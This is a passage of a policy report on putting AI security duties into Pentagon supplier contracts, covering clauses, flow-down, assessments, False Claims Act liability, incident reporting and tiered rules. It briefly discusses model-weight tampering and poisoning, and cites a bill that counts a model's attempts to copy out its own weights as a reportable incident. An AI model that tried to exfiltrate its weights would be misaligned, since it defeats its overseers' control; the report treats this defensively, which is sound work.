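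Measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips, cause less delay if companies begin early. A company that waited for proof of a theft before starting would have to choose between pausing its work and leaving several more models exposed. The Pentagon could pay for site plans and clearance applications now and decide later whether the risk justifies building the site.

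## Writing the rules into contracts, checking compliance and revising them

Once the Pentagon has decided which controls are worth their cost, it has to write them into supplier contracts and check whether the suppliers comply.

### From regulation to contract

The Pentagon ordinarily adds rules to its contracts by amending DFARS. It drafts a clause, the White House budget office reviews it, and the public can comment before the final version appears. Federal procurement law generally requires at least 30 days for comments when a rule would impose significant costs on contractors. Contracting officers then put the final clause into new solicitations, while existing contracts usually keep their terms until the parties amend them.

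Writing a new security rule into contracts takes time. In August 2024, the Pentagon proposed the clause that put CMMC into contracts, and it took effect in November 2025, almost 15 months later. A developer that releases a new model every three months would have released five in that period.

Section 1513 also allows "other similar action", most likely a class deviation, in which an agency lets its contracting officers depart from the standard rules for a whole group of contracts. A deviation can take effect within weeks, but it is easier to challenge in court than a formal rule because a contractor can argue that the agency used it to avoid public comment. The Pentagon could issue a deviation and start the formal rulemaking at the same time, so that a formal rule would later replace the deviation.

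Drafters should be careful about which exemptions they copy from existing clauses. The main DFARS cybersecurity clause has traditionally exempted purchases made up solely of commercial off-the-shelf products. An AI clause with the same exemption might not cover a frontier model sold to the Pentagon in the same form as to other customers.

The Pentagon contracts only with the prime contractor, so it binds other companies through flow-down, where the prime contractor must put the same terms into its subcontracts. If a subcontractor breaks those terms, the Pentagon normally has a claim against the prime contractor, which then has its own claim against the subcontractor. Flow-down can't bind the maker of a base model that anyone can download, because that company doesn't sign a subcontract.

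### Agreements outside the procurement rules

AI companies often sell to the Pentagon through "other transaction" agreements. Congress created these for research and prototypes, so that firms unused to government work could avoid most procurement rules. A successful prototype can lead to a production agreement without a new competition. OpenAI's $200 million deal of June 2025 was one of these prototype agreements.

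DFARS clauses don't apply automatically to these agreements, but Section 1513 does cover them, since a covered entity can have a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon only amended DFARS, a frontier developer working under such an agreement would be covered by the law but have no binding security terms. The Pentagon can fix this by instructing the officials who negotiate these agreements to include a standard security term and to get a senior official's written approval for any departure from it.

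The Pentagon could borrow wording from Gillibrand's June 2026 bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill defines a covered contract as a contract, order or "other agreement" for developing, training, fine-tuning, evaluating, hosting, integrating or providing AI for the department. That list would remove most doubts about which kinds of work are covered.

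Suppliers may negotiate standard terms away. A company with several large customers can refuse terms that a 40-person contractor would have to accept, so the supplier with the most valuable model weights may end up with the weakest obligations. The Pentagon can limit this by making a few terms non-negotiable, such as incident reports and access for assessors, and leaving the choice of controls open.

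### Three companies and one model

Suppose the prime contractor for the adapted open model hires a small specialist to do the fine-tuning and rents computers from a cloud company. A clause calibrated to each company's task might divide the duties like this:

| Subject | Prime contractor | Fine-tuning subcontractor | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base weights | Check the hash, rerun the evaluations and approve one version | Use only that version | No separate duty |
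| Manuals and maintenance logs | Decide which documents the subcontractor may use | Restrict access, and delete its copies once the prime contractor accepts the model | Store only encrypted copies |
| Fine-tuned add-on | Test it and approve its release | Have two people approve changes, and sign the finished file | Load only a file with valid signatures |
| Running system | Hold the keys and review the logs | None, unless it makes repairs | Guard the machines and limit administrators' access |
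| Incidents | Report to the Pentagon and coordinate the response | Report to the Pentagon and the prime contractor | Report to the Pentagon and the prime contractor |

A slightly different division would leave a gap. The subcontractor's duties under a "development" clause might end when it uploads the finished add-on, while the host's duties under a "deployment" clause begin when it loads the model. If the subcontractor uploads the file to a shared folder on Friday and the host loads it on Monday, neither clause covers the weekend, when someone could replace the file with an altered one. On Monday the host would compute a hash from the altered file, so its daily checks of the model against that hash would always succeed. Mechanics would get answers from an altered model even though both companies had complied with their clauses.

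The narrower each company's duties are, the more boundaries like this one there will be, where a duty can go unassigned. The Pentagon can close most of these gaps by making the prime contractor responsible for any duty the contract doesn't assign to someone else. The prime contractor should also submit a chart naming one responsible company for each component at each stage, including transfers, so an official can look for empty boxes before signing. In this example, the host should check the signature the subcontractor made after testing, and the subcontractor should remain responsible until the host accepts the file.

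Reporting deadlines can also create a gap. If the cloud host, the subcontractor and the prime contractor each have 72 hours to notify the next party in the chain, a report can take nine days to reach the Pentagon even if everyone meets their deadline. The existing DFARS clause avoids this by having subcontractors report directly to the Pentagon, and an AI clause should do the same.

The prime contractor may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms. Large cloud companies offer standard contracts and won't readily rewrite them for a $15 million project. The Pentagon could help by agreeing once on the AI terms with each major host, so that any contractor could use that host without negotiating them.

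### The civilian comparison: GSA's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that agencies across the government can use, has already taken an AI clause from draft to contract. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was to go into every contract for AI capabilities and would have given the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA withdrew that license in June and added protection for trade secrets and a chance to correct a breach before termination.

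The June draft covered only large language models that process government data. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* lists encryption, access controls and automated processing that keeps people away from the data among the draft's security duties. Contractors would have needed written consent to move the data off agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorized services. At the end of the contract, they would have had to delete the data and anything custom-built for the government, and certify the deletion. PubKGroup, a procurement news service, also lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

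Industry objected mainly to how many companies the flow-down requirements covered. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that they extended to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no part in the main contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, which publishes open models, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

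GSA largely accepted this argument. The final version passes the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The duties apply only if those subcontractors also perform design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring tasks, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA deleted its definitions of the four supply-chain roles. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, report a material violation within 72 hours, and document its compliance.

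The final clause gives the contractor seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or performance, and lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which would help the prime contractor deal with a cloud host.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a class deviation, about seven months after the first draft. GSA planned to add it to its main multi-agency contracts on November 6. It has also promised a formal rulemaking but has not given dates for it. Pentagon offices can order from those contracts, so the clause may apply to some military purchases.

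The clause is tailored to technology mostly through its scope. It covers the adapted open model and the frontier model but not the parts model, which isn't a language model. It sets no security levels for the language models it covers, so broadly the same duties apply to a chatbot that drafts routine letters and a system that analyzes sensitive records. The clause is better tailored to companies' tasks, since whether the duties apply to a subcontractor depends on its work and access to data.

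Contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign origin and control down to the makers of certain open-source components or of "fully open" models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Will notes that this exception doesn't cover models that publish only their weights. The base of the adapted open model is probably in that group, but its maker handles no government data and so is probably not a subcontractor under GSA's definition. The contractor would then have to investigate the model's origin by itself.

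A rule that applies only to companies that handle government data would protect the Pentagon mainly against leaks. A company can supply poisoned model weights without handling any of that data. Section 1513 explicitly covers tampering, so the Pentagon's clause should also apply to any subcontractor that can alter the model. If the model's maker has not signed a contract, the contractor has to test the model it downloads.

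### What each kind of check can find

A contract can require a company to assess itself, hire an assessor, admit government inspectors or send the Pentagon continuous evidence from its systems.

| Method | What it can detect | Cost to a small company, using CMMC estimates where available | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Missing controls that staff recognize and admit | $37,000 per three-year cycle | Optimism, ignorance or dishonesty |
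| Third-party certification | Missing controls and poor records at the time of the visit | $105,000 per three-year cycle | The company chooses and pays the assessor, and the result goes out of date |
| Government assessment | The same faults, plus weaknesses that secret intelligence shows attackers are using | $13,000 per cycle on top of certification; the Pentagon pays its own assessors | Too few assessors, and pressure from the office that wants the system |
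| Continuous monitoring | A changed hash, a new administrator or a disabled log, often within hours | No comparable estimate; setup plus yearly running costs | Blind spots, too many alerts, or false data from a compromised system |

Self-assessments can be badly wrong, as one by the defense contractor MORSECORP was. In January 2021 the company gave itself 104 out of 110 points for SP 800-171. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the correct score was −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023.

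Outside assessors may lose customers if they are strict. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories polluted less. Cybersecurity is harder to measure than pollution, but the Pentagon could also assign assessors randomly and pay them from a central fund.

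Periodic assessments are better at finding careless habits than a single act of sabotage. Suppose the parts contractor makes 5,000 edits to its supply records in a year and an assessor examines a random 100. If 2% of the edits lacked approval, the assessor would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If an insider made one malicious edit, the assessor would have a 2% chance of finding it. Software that compares every edit with the approval list would catch an unapproved one, but it would miss a malicious edit that a careless reviewer had approved.

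A certificate also quickly goes out of date when the product changes. A supplier that updates its model every three months would deliver 12 versions during a three-year certification. It makes more sense to certify the company's working methods and facilities every few years, and to check the hash, test results and changes for each version.

Congress has been moving toward this approach. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a framework for putting AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would reuse earlier security approvals, monitor the systems continuously and keep a registry of each version's security status. The proposal requires that it be integrated with the Section 1513 framework. The negotiated version of the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives'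 *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot program for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems.

Monitoring shouldn't replace the other methods, since somebody has to check that the sensors are in the right places. For the parts model, self-assessment, automatic comparison of edits and approvals, and occasional unannounced government checks should be enough. The adapted open model needs an outside assessor to look at how its three companies work together, because none of them can see the whole chain. Government assessors should concentrate on the frontier model, where intelligence about foreign attackers is most useful and there are few suppliers.

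### Liability for false statements

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that signs a compliance statement without checking it can still be liable. The act covers requests for government money generally, including those made under "other transaction" agreements. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. MORSECORP agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that included its inaccurate score. With outside CMMC assessments suspended, the Pentagon depends more on companies' own statements, such as that score.

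The falsehood must also be material, meaning important to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that the government paying a claim despite knowing that the company broke a requirement is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. So if a contracting officer knows that a supplier has skipped its hash checks and keeps paying without comment, this weakens any later case. The Pentagon should identify the requirements that affect payment and record any exception in writing, with an end date.

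Tailoring can make liability clearer. It is hard to prove that a company lied about taking "appropriate" care of model weights, but a statement that no more than 20 people could copy them is either true or false. The statement also has to match the contract. If the prime contractor certifies that "the system" complies, it may be vouching for a cloud host's locks without ever having seen them. Each company should certify the facts it can check, and the prime contractor should certify that it has collected the other companies' statements and resolved any contradictions.

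The threat of triple damages can also discourage a company from looking for faults or reporting them. A company that finds an honest mistake in its own assessment should have a short period, perhaps 30 days, to correct it without losing the contract.

### Reporting incidents

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would apply to contractors with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these companies would have to report national security incidents, such as theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. They would also have to describe their security measures and who has access to the weights, and certify at least every 90 days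 that this information is still accurate and complete. The Pentagon would have 180 days to issue the regulations.

Over 18 months of use, the frontier model's supplier would make about six certifications. This should keep the Pentagon's information up to date, and each certification would be a new statement for which the company could be liable. The seven-day deadline still allows long delays, because a company could spend weeks deciding whether a flaw is material. A better rule would also require a report within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after anyone at the company first noticed the problem. If the company were still unsure by then, it would file a preliminary report.

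The bill's threshold would leave out the parts model and the adapted open model. Gillibrand's June bill has no dollar threshold, but its reporting definitions concern suppliers of frontier models, which the Secretary of Defense would designate. Its list of incidents is more useful for tampering. It includes poisoned training data, unauthorized changes to checkpoints, safety filters or update mechanisms, and attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. The Pentagon could use that list for all three systems and require small contractors to report only the events that could affect their products.

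The House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 contains a broader program, in which a "covered AI incident" would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a material loss of performance, and near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A month of badly wrong fuel pump forecasts could count even without evidence of an attack. Including such cases is sensible because poisoning and ordinary error can look the same at first.

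*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), another alert from Wiley, objects that the definitions are extremely broad and that the draft doesn't make clear who would have to report. It also suggests companies may hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon. The draft protects people who report in good faith from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". This might not reassure companies, since the Pentagon could investigate the same facts and act on what it found. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The Pentagon could offer similar protection for honest mistakes and near misses, while excluding deliberate violations and concealment.

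Neither proposal was law on December 8, 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the defense bill. The House had passed its version on July 22. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had differences to settle. Banks has said he worked on insider-threat reporting by AI contractors for the defense bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, so such terms could become law even if the separate bill doesn't pass. If they do, the Pentagon should accept one report for all its programs, so that a company dealing with a break-in doesn't have to fill in several forms about the same stolen file.

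### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Some frontier developers have also promised outside audits. They made voluntary commitments to the president in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

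The accord can't yet substitute for checks under Section 1513. A voluntary promise gives the Pentagon no contractual remedy, and an auditor hired before the standards exist may measure whatever the company prefers. The accord's six companies include only four of the eight that agreed in May to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, leaving out Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. The audits could still prevent some duplicate work. The Pentagon could require a supplier to hand over the full audit report, accept the parts that test the same controls and send its own assessors to examine the rest.

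### Keeping the rules current

A system's risk can change while its contract stays the same. The contract should therefore list events that require a new decision about the level of protection:

| System | Event | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Parts model | Software starts ordering parts without staff review | Stricter tampering controls before the change takes effect |
| Adapted open model | The subcontractor retrains all the weights instead of an add-on | Secrecy rules extend to the whole model file |
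| Adapted open model | The Pentagon releases the manuals to the public | Secrecy rules for the manuals and add-on end, but tampering controls continue |
| Frontier model | An open-weight model matches it on the Pentagon's own tests | The level against theft may fall from SL4 to SL3, but the level against tampering stays at SL4 |
| Any system | Attackers exploit a component that several suppliers use | Temporary extra controls for every affected supplier |

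A supplier will notice reasons to lower its security level but has little incentive to mention reasons to raise it, so the contract should require it to report changes in how it builds or runs the model. The Pentagon should watch for changes in how the model is used and in the threat. A named official should decide within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, whether to change the level. The old level should apply until then unless the danger is urgent.

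Raising a security level also costs money. Under many government contracts, the Pentagon can order certain changes and adjust the price afterwards, but standard terms for commercial products require both sides to agree. If the Pentagon lowers the frontier model's protection against theft from SL4 to SL3, it could add an option to return to SL4 at an agreed price within a set time. Without that option, it would have to negotiate just after learning of a new threat, when it would have the least time to look for another supplier.

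Expiry dates make officials reconsider rules they would otherwise leave in place. A limit on who may copy a model's weights could end after 18 months unless the Pentagon renewed it and gave a reason. Controls against tampering should continue by default, because a busy office could accidentally let them lapse. The guidance also needs review dates. Jackson's proposed amendment on insider threats would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance within 180 days of enactment, assess the risks, and update the guidance within a year of enactment.

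Technical details change faster than contracts or regulations, so they should go in an annex to the clause. The clause would specify who must protect what, to what level, and what happens after a breach. The annex would list approved signature methods, file formats and tests for poisoned data. The Pentagon could then replace a broken signature method without amending DFARS.

If a new annex imposed large costs on contractors, they could argue that the Pentagon had made a new rule without the required public comment. A clause that automatically adopts the latest version of an outside document can also cause trouble. The DFARS cybersecurity clause required contractors to follow the version of NIST SP 800-171 in force when the Pentagon issued a solicitation. In May 2024, shortly before NIST published a third revision, the Pentagon had to issue a class deviation to keep contractors on the second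 revision. An AI clause should name a version, let the Pentagon adopt a later one after notice, and give companies time to change, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

Subcontracts should also refer to the current annex, or the fine-tuning company could still be using a signature method that the cloud host no longer accepts. The Pentagon should also publish each new annex with its changes marked. GSA said it did not expect to post a line-by-line comparison for its clause, which leaves every contractor to work out the differences alone. A large developer has lawyers for that, but at a 40-person company the job may fall to the engineer who maintains the model.

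## Choosing between narrow rules and a common baseline

Under the rules described so far, the parts contractor, a cloud host and the frontier developer would have different duties. The Pentagon could instead give every AI supplier the same list of controls, which would be simpler to write, teach and check. Congress favored tailoring in Section 1513 but left the Pentagon considerable freedom to decide how narrow the rules should be.

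### The case for tailoring

Tailoring puts effort where a loss would be worst, provided the Pentagon can tell where that is. Suppose a critical system has a 1% yearly chance of a serious loss under strict rules, 3% under a common baseline and 8% under light rules. If officials put such a system in the strict tier with probability q, and otherwise in the light one, its average risk under tailoring is

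q × 1% + (1 − q) × 8%

This is lower than the baseline's 3% only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the Pentagon strengthened the light tier enough to cut the risk there to 5%, officials would need to be right only half the time. A decent minimum for everyone makes tailoring safer because it limits the damage when someone misjudges a system. Misjudgments are most likely with systems like the parts model, which looks harmless by every measure of size.

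Tailoring also spares small suppliers from controls they don't need, such as a bandwidth limit on the tiny parts model. The saving is limited because the contractor has to follow SP 800-171 whatever the AI rules require. It also has to find out which rules apply. If it paid a consultant $20,000 to learn that it could skip $15,000 worth of controls, it would lose $5,000. The Pentagon can prevent this by stating the tier in the solicitation.

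Lighter rules might attract more bidders, and the fear of losing suppliers was one reason the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments. But heavy rules don't always drive companies away. The law firm Freshfields says companies accepted earlier defense security terms without investing enough to understand or meet them, while those that invested early gained a competitive advantage. It expects much the same with AI. An overly strict rule may therefore reduce the number of honest bids without changing the total. There is little direct evidence about how AI security terms affect bidding.

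The best argument for tailoring is that general standards miss some threats. Tech Policy Press reports warnings from AI and safety engineering experts that commercially developed AI gives adversaries more ways to undermine military systems, and nothing in SP 800-171 would reveal an altered model. This supports writing rules for AI, but those rules don't necessarily have to be narrow. The Pentagon could require every AI supplier to sign its model files and record where its data came from. It needs a further reason to justify a separate rule for one kind of model, such as that an assessor can retrain the parts model overnight but can't retrain the frontier model.

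### The case against, with the best replies

Attackers look for the least protected copy. Suppose three companies hold the same fine-tuned weights, and a thief would succeed 2% of the time at two of them and 10% at the third. A well-informed thief would target the third company, so halving the risk at the other two does not reduce that thief's chance of success. The best response is to attach the security level to the component instead of the company. Every company with a readable copy would meet the same level, while a company that holds only encrypted files could meet a lower one. This would not stop intruders who enter through a maintenance or payroll firm that holds no part of the AI system but connects to a company that does. Only basic controls at every contractor would reduce that risk.

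Companies can also get into a lower tier by, for example, splitting a contract to stay below a dollar threshold. But some avoidance improves security. If stricter rules apply to companies that hold readable weights, a company can escape them by deleting copies it doesn't need, which makes theft harder. The Pentagon should therefore choose criteria for which the easiest way to reach a lower tier also reduces the risk, such as the number of people who can copy the weights rather than contract value.

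Many variants are expensive to learn and audit. In 2020, GAO compared the rules four federal agencies had set for states that handle their data. It found that 49% to 79% of each agency's requirements had parameters that conflicted with another agency's, such as how many failed log-ins should lock an account. The problem persists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three major rules that parts of the Department of Homeland Security are pursuing at once, each with its own definitions, timelines and reporting requirements.

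AI rules could multiply even faster, because three kinds of system, four tasks, three levels of protection against theft and three against tampering make 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 possible packages. The Pentagon can avoid writing 108 rulebooks by combining modules. One common module, plus one for each kind of system, task and level of protection, makes 1 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 modules. Someone still has to check that the modules work together. For instance, if one module forbids any recovery of lost encryption keys, suppliers could lose access to old versions that another module requires them to keep for investigations.

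Narrow definitions go out of date quickly, as compute thresholds already have, but common lists go out of date too. Respondents to a White House consultation on cybersecurity rules complained that regulations soon become outdated and that prescriptive checklists divert effort from real threats, according to a summary by the R Street Institute, a think tank. The wording of a rule probably matters more than how many companies it covers. For example, a requirement to detect unauthorized changes to a model will outlast one that names a file format.

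The objection about staff shortages is harder to answer. If the Pentagon bought 500 AI systems and an official needed three weeks to design a package for each, the work would take about 30 person-years, and many of the models would change before it was finished. Officials can save most of that time by writing packages for common kinds of system and reviewing only a few systems individually. They would still need people to check that suppliers had described their systems honestly, though this takes less expertise than designing packages.

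Finally, suppliers with bargaining power will ask for exceptions. An official can defend a common rule more easily than a narrow one, because every other supplier has accepted it. But uniform rules also lead to waivers when an important supplier can't comply, and a private waiver is harder for Congress to see than a published tier. The Pentagon could keep a register of exceptions, with reasons and end dates, and give it to the congressional defense committees.

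### Section 866 and the order to harmonize

Congress asked for both narrow rules and a common baseline in the same act. In Section 866, it told the Pentagon to standardize cybersecurity requirements across the defense industrial base, reduce contract-specific ones, and report to Congress by June 1, 2026, according to Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) called this a "sweeping demand". In Section 1513, Congress asked for requirements that fit particular technologies and tasks, but it also wanted the extra requirements for the most capable systems to suit all Pentagon software where feasible.

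A rule-writer can follow all of these instructions by distinguishing rules for a technology from rules for a single contract. A duty to sign the weights file is a technology rule if it appears in the same form in every contract for a language model. A program office that invents its own signature rule creates the kind of requirement that Section 866 is meant to reduce. The Pentagon should therefore tailor rules to categories of technology and make rules for a single contract only as rare exceptions.

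The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has explored a similar structure for critical infrastructure. ONCD (2024) wanted regulators to recognize each other's baseline requirements so that each could concentrate on its own sector. R Street found that many respondents wanted rules tailored to their sectors anyway, despite the office's aim of a common baseline. For Pentagon AI, the layers could look like this:

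| Layer | Who follows it | Examples | Instruction it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common floor | Every contractor that holds sensitive information or part of an AI system | Access controls, encrypted storage, one deadline for incident reports | Section 866 |
| Additions for high-risk software | Suppliers of any software whose theft or alteration would do grave harm | Signed releases, two-person approval of changes, limits on outgoing data | Section 1513's preference for general designs |
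| AI modules | Suppliers that do the relevant work on an AI system | Records of where training data came from, tests on the final data mixture, detection of copying through answers | Section 1513's duty to tailor |

Many supposed AI controls also apply to other software. Signing a weights file works the same way as signing any other software release, so it belongs in the middle layer, where it would also protect a targeting program that uses no AI. The AI modules would then be fairly short, mostly covering poisoned data, leaks through a model's answers and the special problems of storing and testing weights.

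The lower layers must also set the limits for the higher ones. If the common baseline gives contractors 72 hours to report a break-in, an AI module with a 48-hour deadline for the same break-in would recreate the conflicts GAO found. The baseline is currently unsettled because the Pentagon suspended part of CMMC six weeks after the Section 866 deadline. AI modules that refer to the baseline would survive changes to it better than ones that repeat its contents.

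### Bank rules and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulation is the best-documented example of a government tailoring rules and then having to defend them after a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold for those standards to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories by size and several other signs of risk.

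Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. On March 9, 2023, its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and its managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10, when it had about $212 billion in assets. The estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund was $16.1 billion, according to the legal research site beSpacific.

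In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, and then its approach to tailoring. Raising the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion had delayed that supervision by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while it was growing fast. Even after it crossed $100 billion, the bank had a long transition period. Its first stress test by the regulator would have come in 2024, rather than in 2020 as under the old rules.

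The review also tested whether the bank would have met a rule requiring banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the version in force before 2019, the bank would have fallen short every month from March 2022, by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. A lighter version would have applied to the bank from late 2023. Under that version, it had 102.5% of the assets it needed at the end of February 2023, ten days before it failed.

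An extra $14 billion would not have stopped the run, since it was at most a tenth of what customers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw. The stricter rule might have helped earlier, because the bank would have had to publish its results and would have been under pressure to fix the shortfall a year before the run. The review acknowledges that the bank could also have avoided the old rule by deliberately keeping its foreign exposure below $10 billion, since it would have faced the full requirement only because its exposure exceeded that amount.

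The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, objected to blaming the 2018 law for the bank's failure and pointed to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of credit. A separate review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) found, according to the ABA Banking Journal, that supervision hadn't evolved as the bank grew and that examiners didn't look closely at how rising interest rates would affect its investments. It recommended tailoring supervision of regional banks to their most important risks. The law firm Davis Polk took this to mean that the failure came partly from too little tailoring, and warned against using the earlier review to justify weakening due process and transparency in bank supervision.

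These accounts are more compatible than their presentation suggests. The rules before 2018 were also tailored, but with different thresholds, so the failure doesn't show whether tailored rules are better than uniform ones. The central bank had tailored mostly by size, which was a poor guide to the risk at a bank whose deposits were mostly uninsured and came from one closely connected industry. A rule-writer who ranked AI suppliers by revenue or contract value would make the same mistake.

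### Chemical plants in four tiers

The United States also ran a tiered program to protect chemical plants from terrorists, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, from 2007 until Congress let its authority expire in July 2023. Facilities that held more than set amounts of certain chemicals had to report them. The Department of Homeland Security sorted the riskiest facilities into four tiers, and each of these wrote its own security plan to meet 18 performance standards. The department judged whether a plan would achieve the required result but did not prescribe specific measures, such as fence height. Because each site had its own plan, the program was nearly as tailored as possible.

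It overwhelmed the department. In 2013, GAO estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,120 plans. The work went much faster after the department streamlined its reviews. By April 2015, about 900 facilities were waiting, and GAO expected the reviews to take nine to twelve months. An agency can evidently learn to tailor rules faster, but the program was by then eight years old, and the Pentagon has been buying large language models for less time than that.

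The tiers also rested on poor information. In 2015, GAO estimated that 44% of facilities with a risk of toxic release, more than 2,700 out of 6,400, had misreported how far a cloud of gas could travel and still harm people. The department had used these figures to rank facilities without checking them. GAO also found that 34 of the first 69 facilities to receive compliance inspections weren't fully following their approved plans. A fertilizer depot in West, Texas, never reported its large stock of ammonium nitrate, so officials didn't know to rank it. The depot exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people, though better security might not have prevented the explosion.

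In 2014, Congress let facilities in the lower two tiers adopt a standard set of measures and get approval quickly. GAO found that only 2 of nearly 2,500 eligible facilities had done so by April 2017. Most had probably already paid for their own plans, so the low uptake isn't strong evidence that companies prefer tailored rules. It does suggest that the Pentagon should publish standard packages before suppliers invest in custom ones.

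The program's guidance also became outdated. GAO reported in 2020 that the department hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and roughly 3,300 facilities were then in the program. But when facilities avoided the rules, they often reduced the danger. The department said that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings of dangerous chemicals, and many of them left the tiers as a result.

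### What carries over to AI

Both regimes relied on companies to supply much of the information that determined how strictly officials treated them, and AI rules will too. If every error changed a facility's tier, a 44% error rate in reporting would fall short of the 71% accuracy that tailoring needed in the earlier example, but many of the errors may not have done so. The Pentagon should itself check the few facts that matter most, such as who can alter the model and whether a person reviews its output.

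Rapid change is an even bigger problem with AI. Silicon Valley Bank took about two years to triple in size, but the parts model could move into a higher tier in an afternoon if someone set its forecasts to trigger orders automatically. Transition periods must also be much shorter, because the Pentagon may use a frontier model for only 18 months. The bank's first stress test would have come more than two years after it entered a stricter category.

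Old ratings can also persist. The team that took over supervision of the bank inherited a "satisfactory" rating and found it hard to justify a quick downgrade. The Pentagon could avoid this by treating a major change of use as a new application, so that officials don't have to prove their colleagues were wrong.

Other lessons from chemical and bank regulation don't transfer to AI. A chemical plant is safer when it stores less, and inspectors can measure what is in its tanks, but they can't count hidden copies of a model. AI rule-writers will also learn more slowly from errors, because everyone sees a bank failure or an explosion, while a government may never discover that a rival has its model. And an AI company can stop selling to the Pentagon more easily than a bank can leave its regulator, which limits how strict any tier can be.

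### Excluding suppliers instead

If the Pentagon refuses to buy from a risky supplier, it doesn't have to work out what duties that supplier should have. In Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress ordered the Pentagon to exclude and remove certain AI from its systems. The Congressional Research Service's guide to the act names the Chinese developer DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the ban also covers AI from "covered nations", a legal term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

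A ban is easy to administer, because an official needs to know only who made the model. It also suits a threat that tests can't reliably detect. If a hostile government could order a developer to plant a backdoor, even strict duties on the American contractor would give little assurance that the weights didn't contain one. But origin is a crude measure of danger. A Chinese model that a contractor runs on an isolated network for low-stakes work may be safer than an American one with careless security, yet the ban allows only the American model unless the Pentagon grants an exception.

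By Raschka's estimates, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so the ban sets back the contractor adapting an open model by about that much. That seems a reasonable sacrifice when a wrong answer could endanger aircrews. But an American company could still distill a Chinese model and sell the result under its own name, and the Pentagon might never know unless the contract required the supplier to disclose it.

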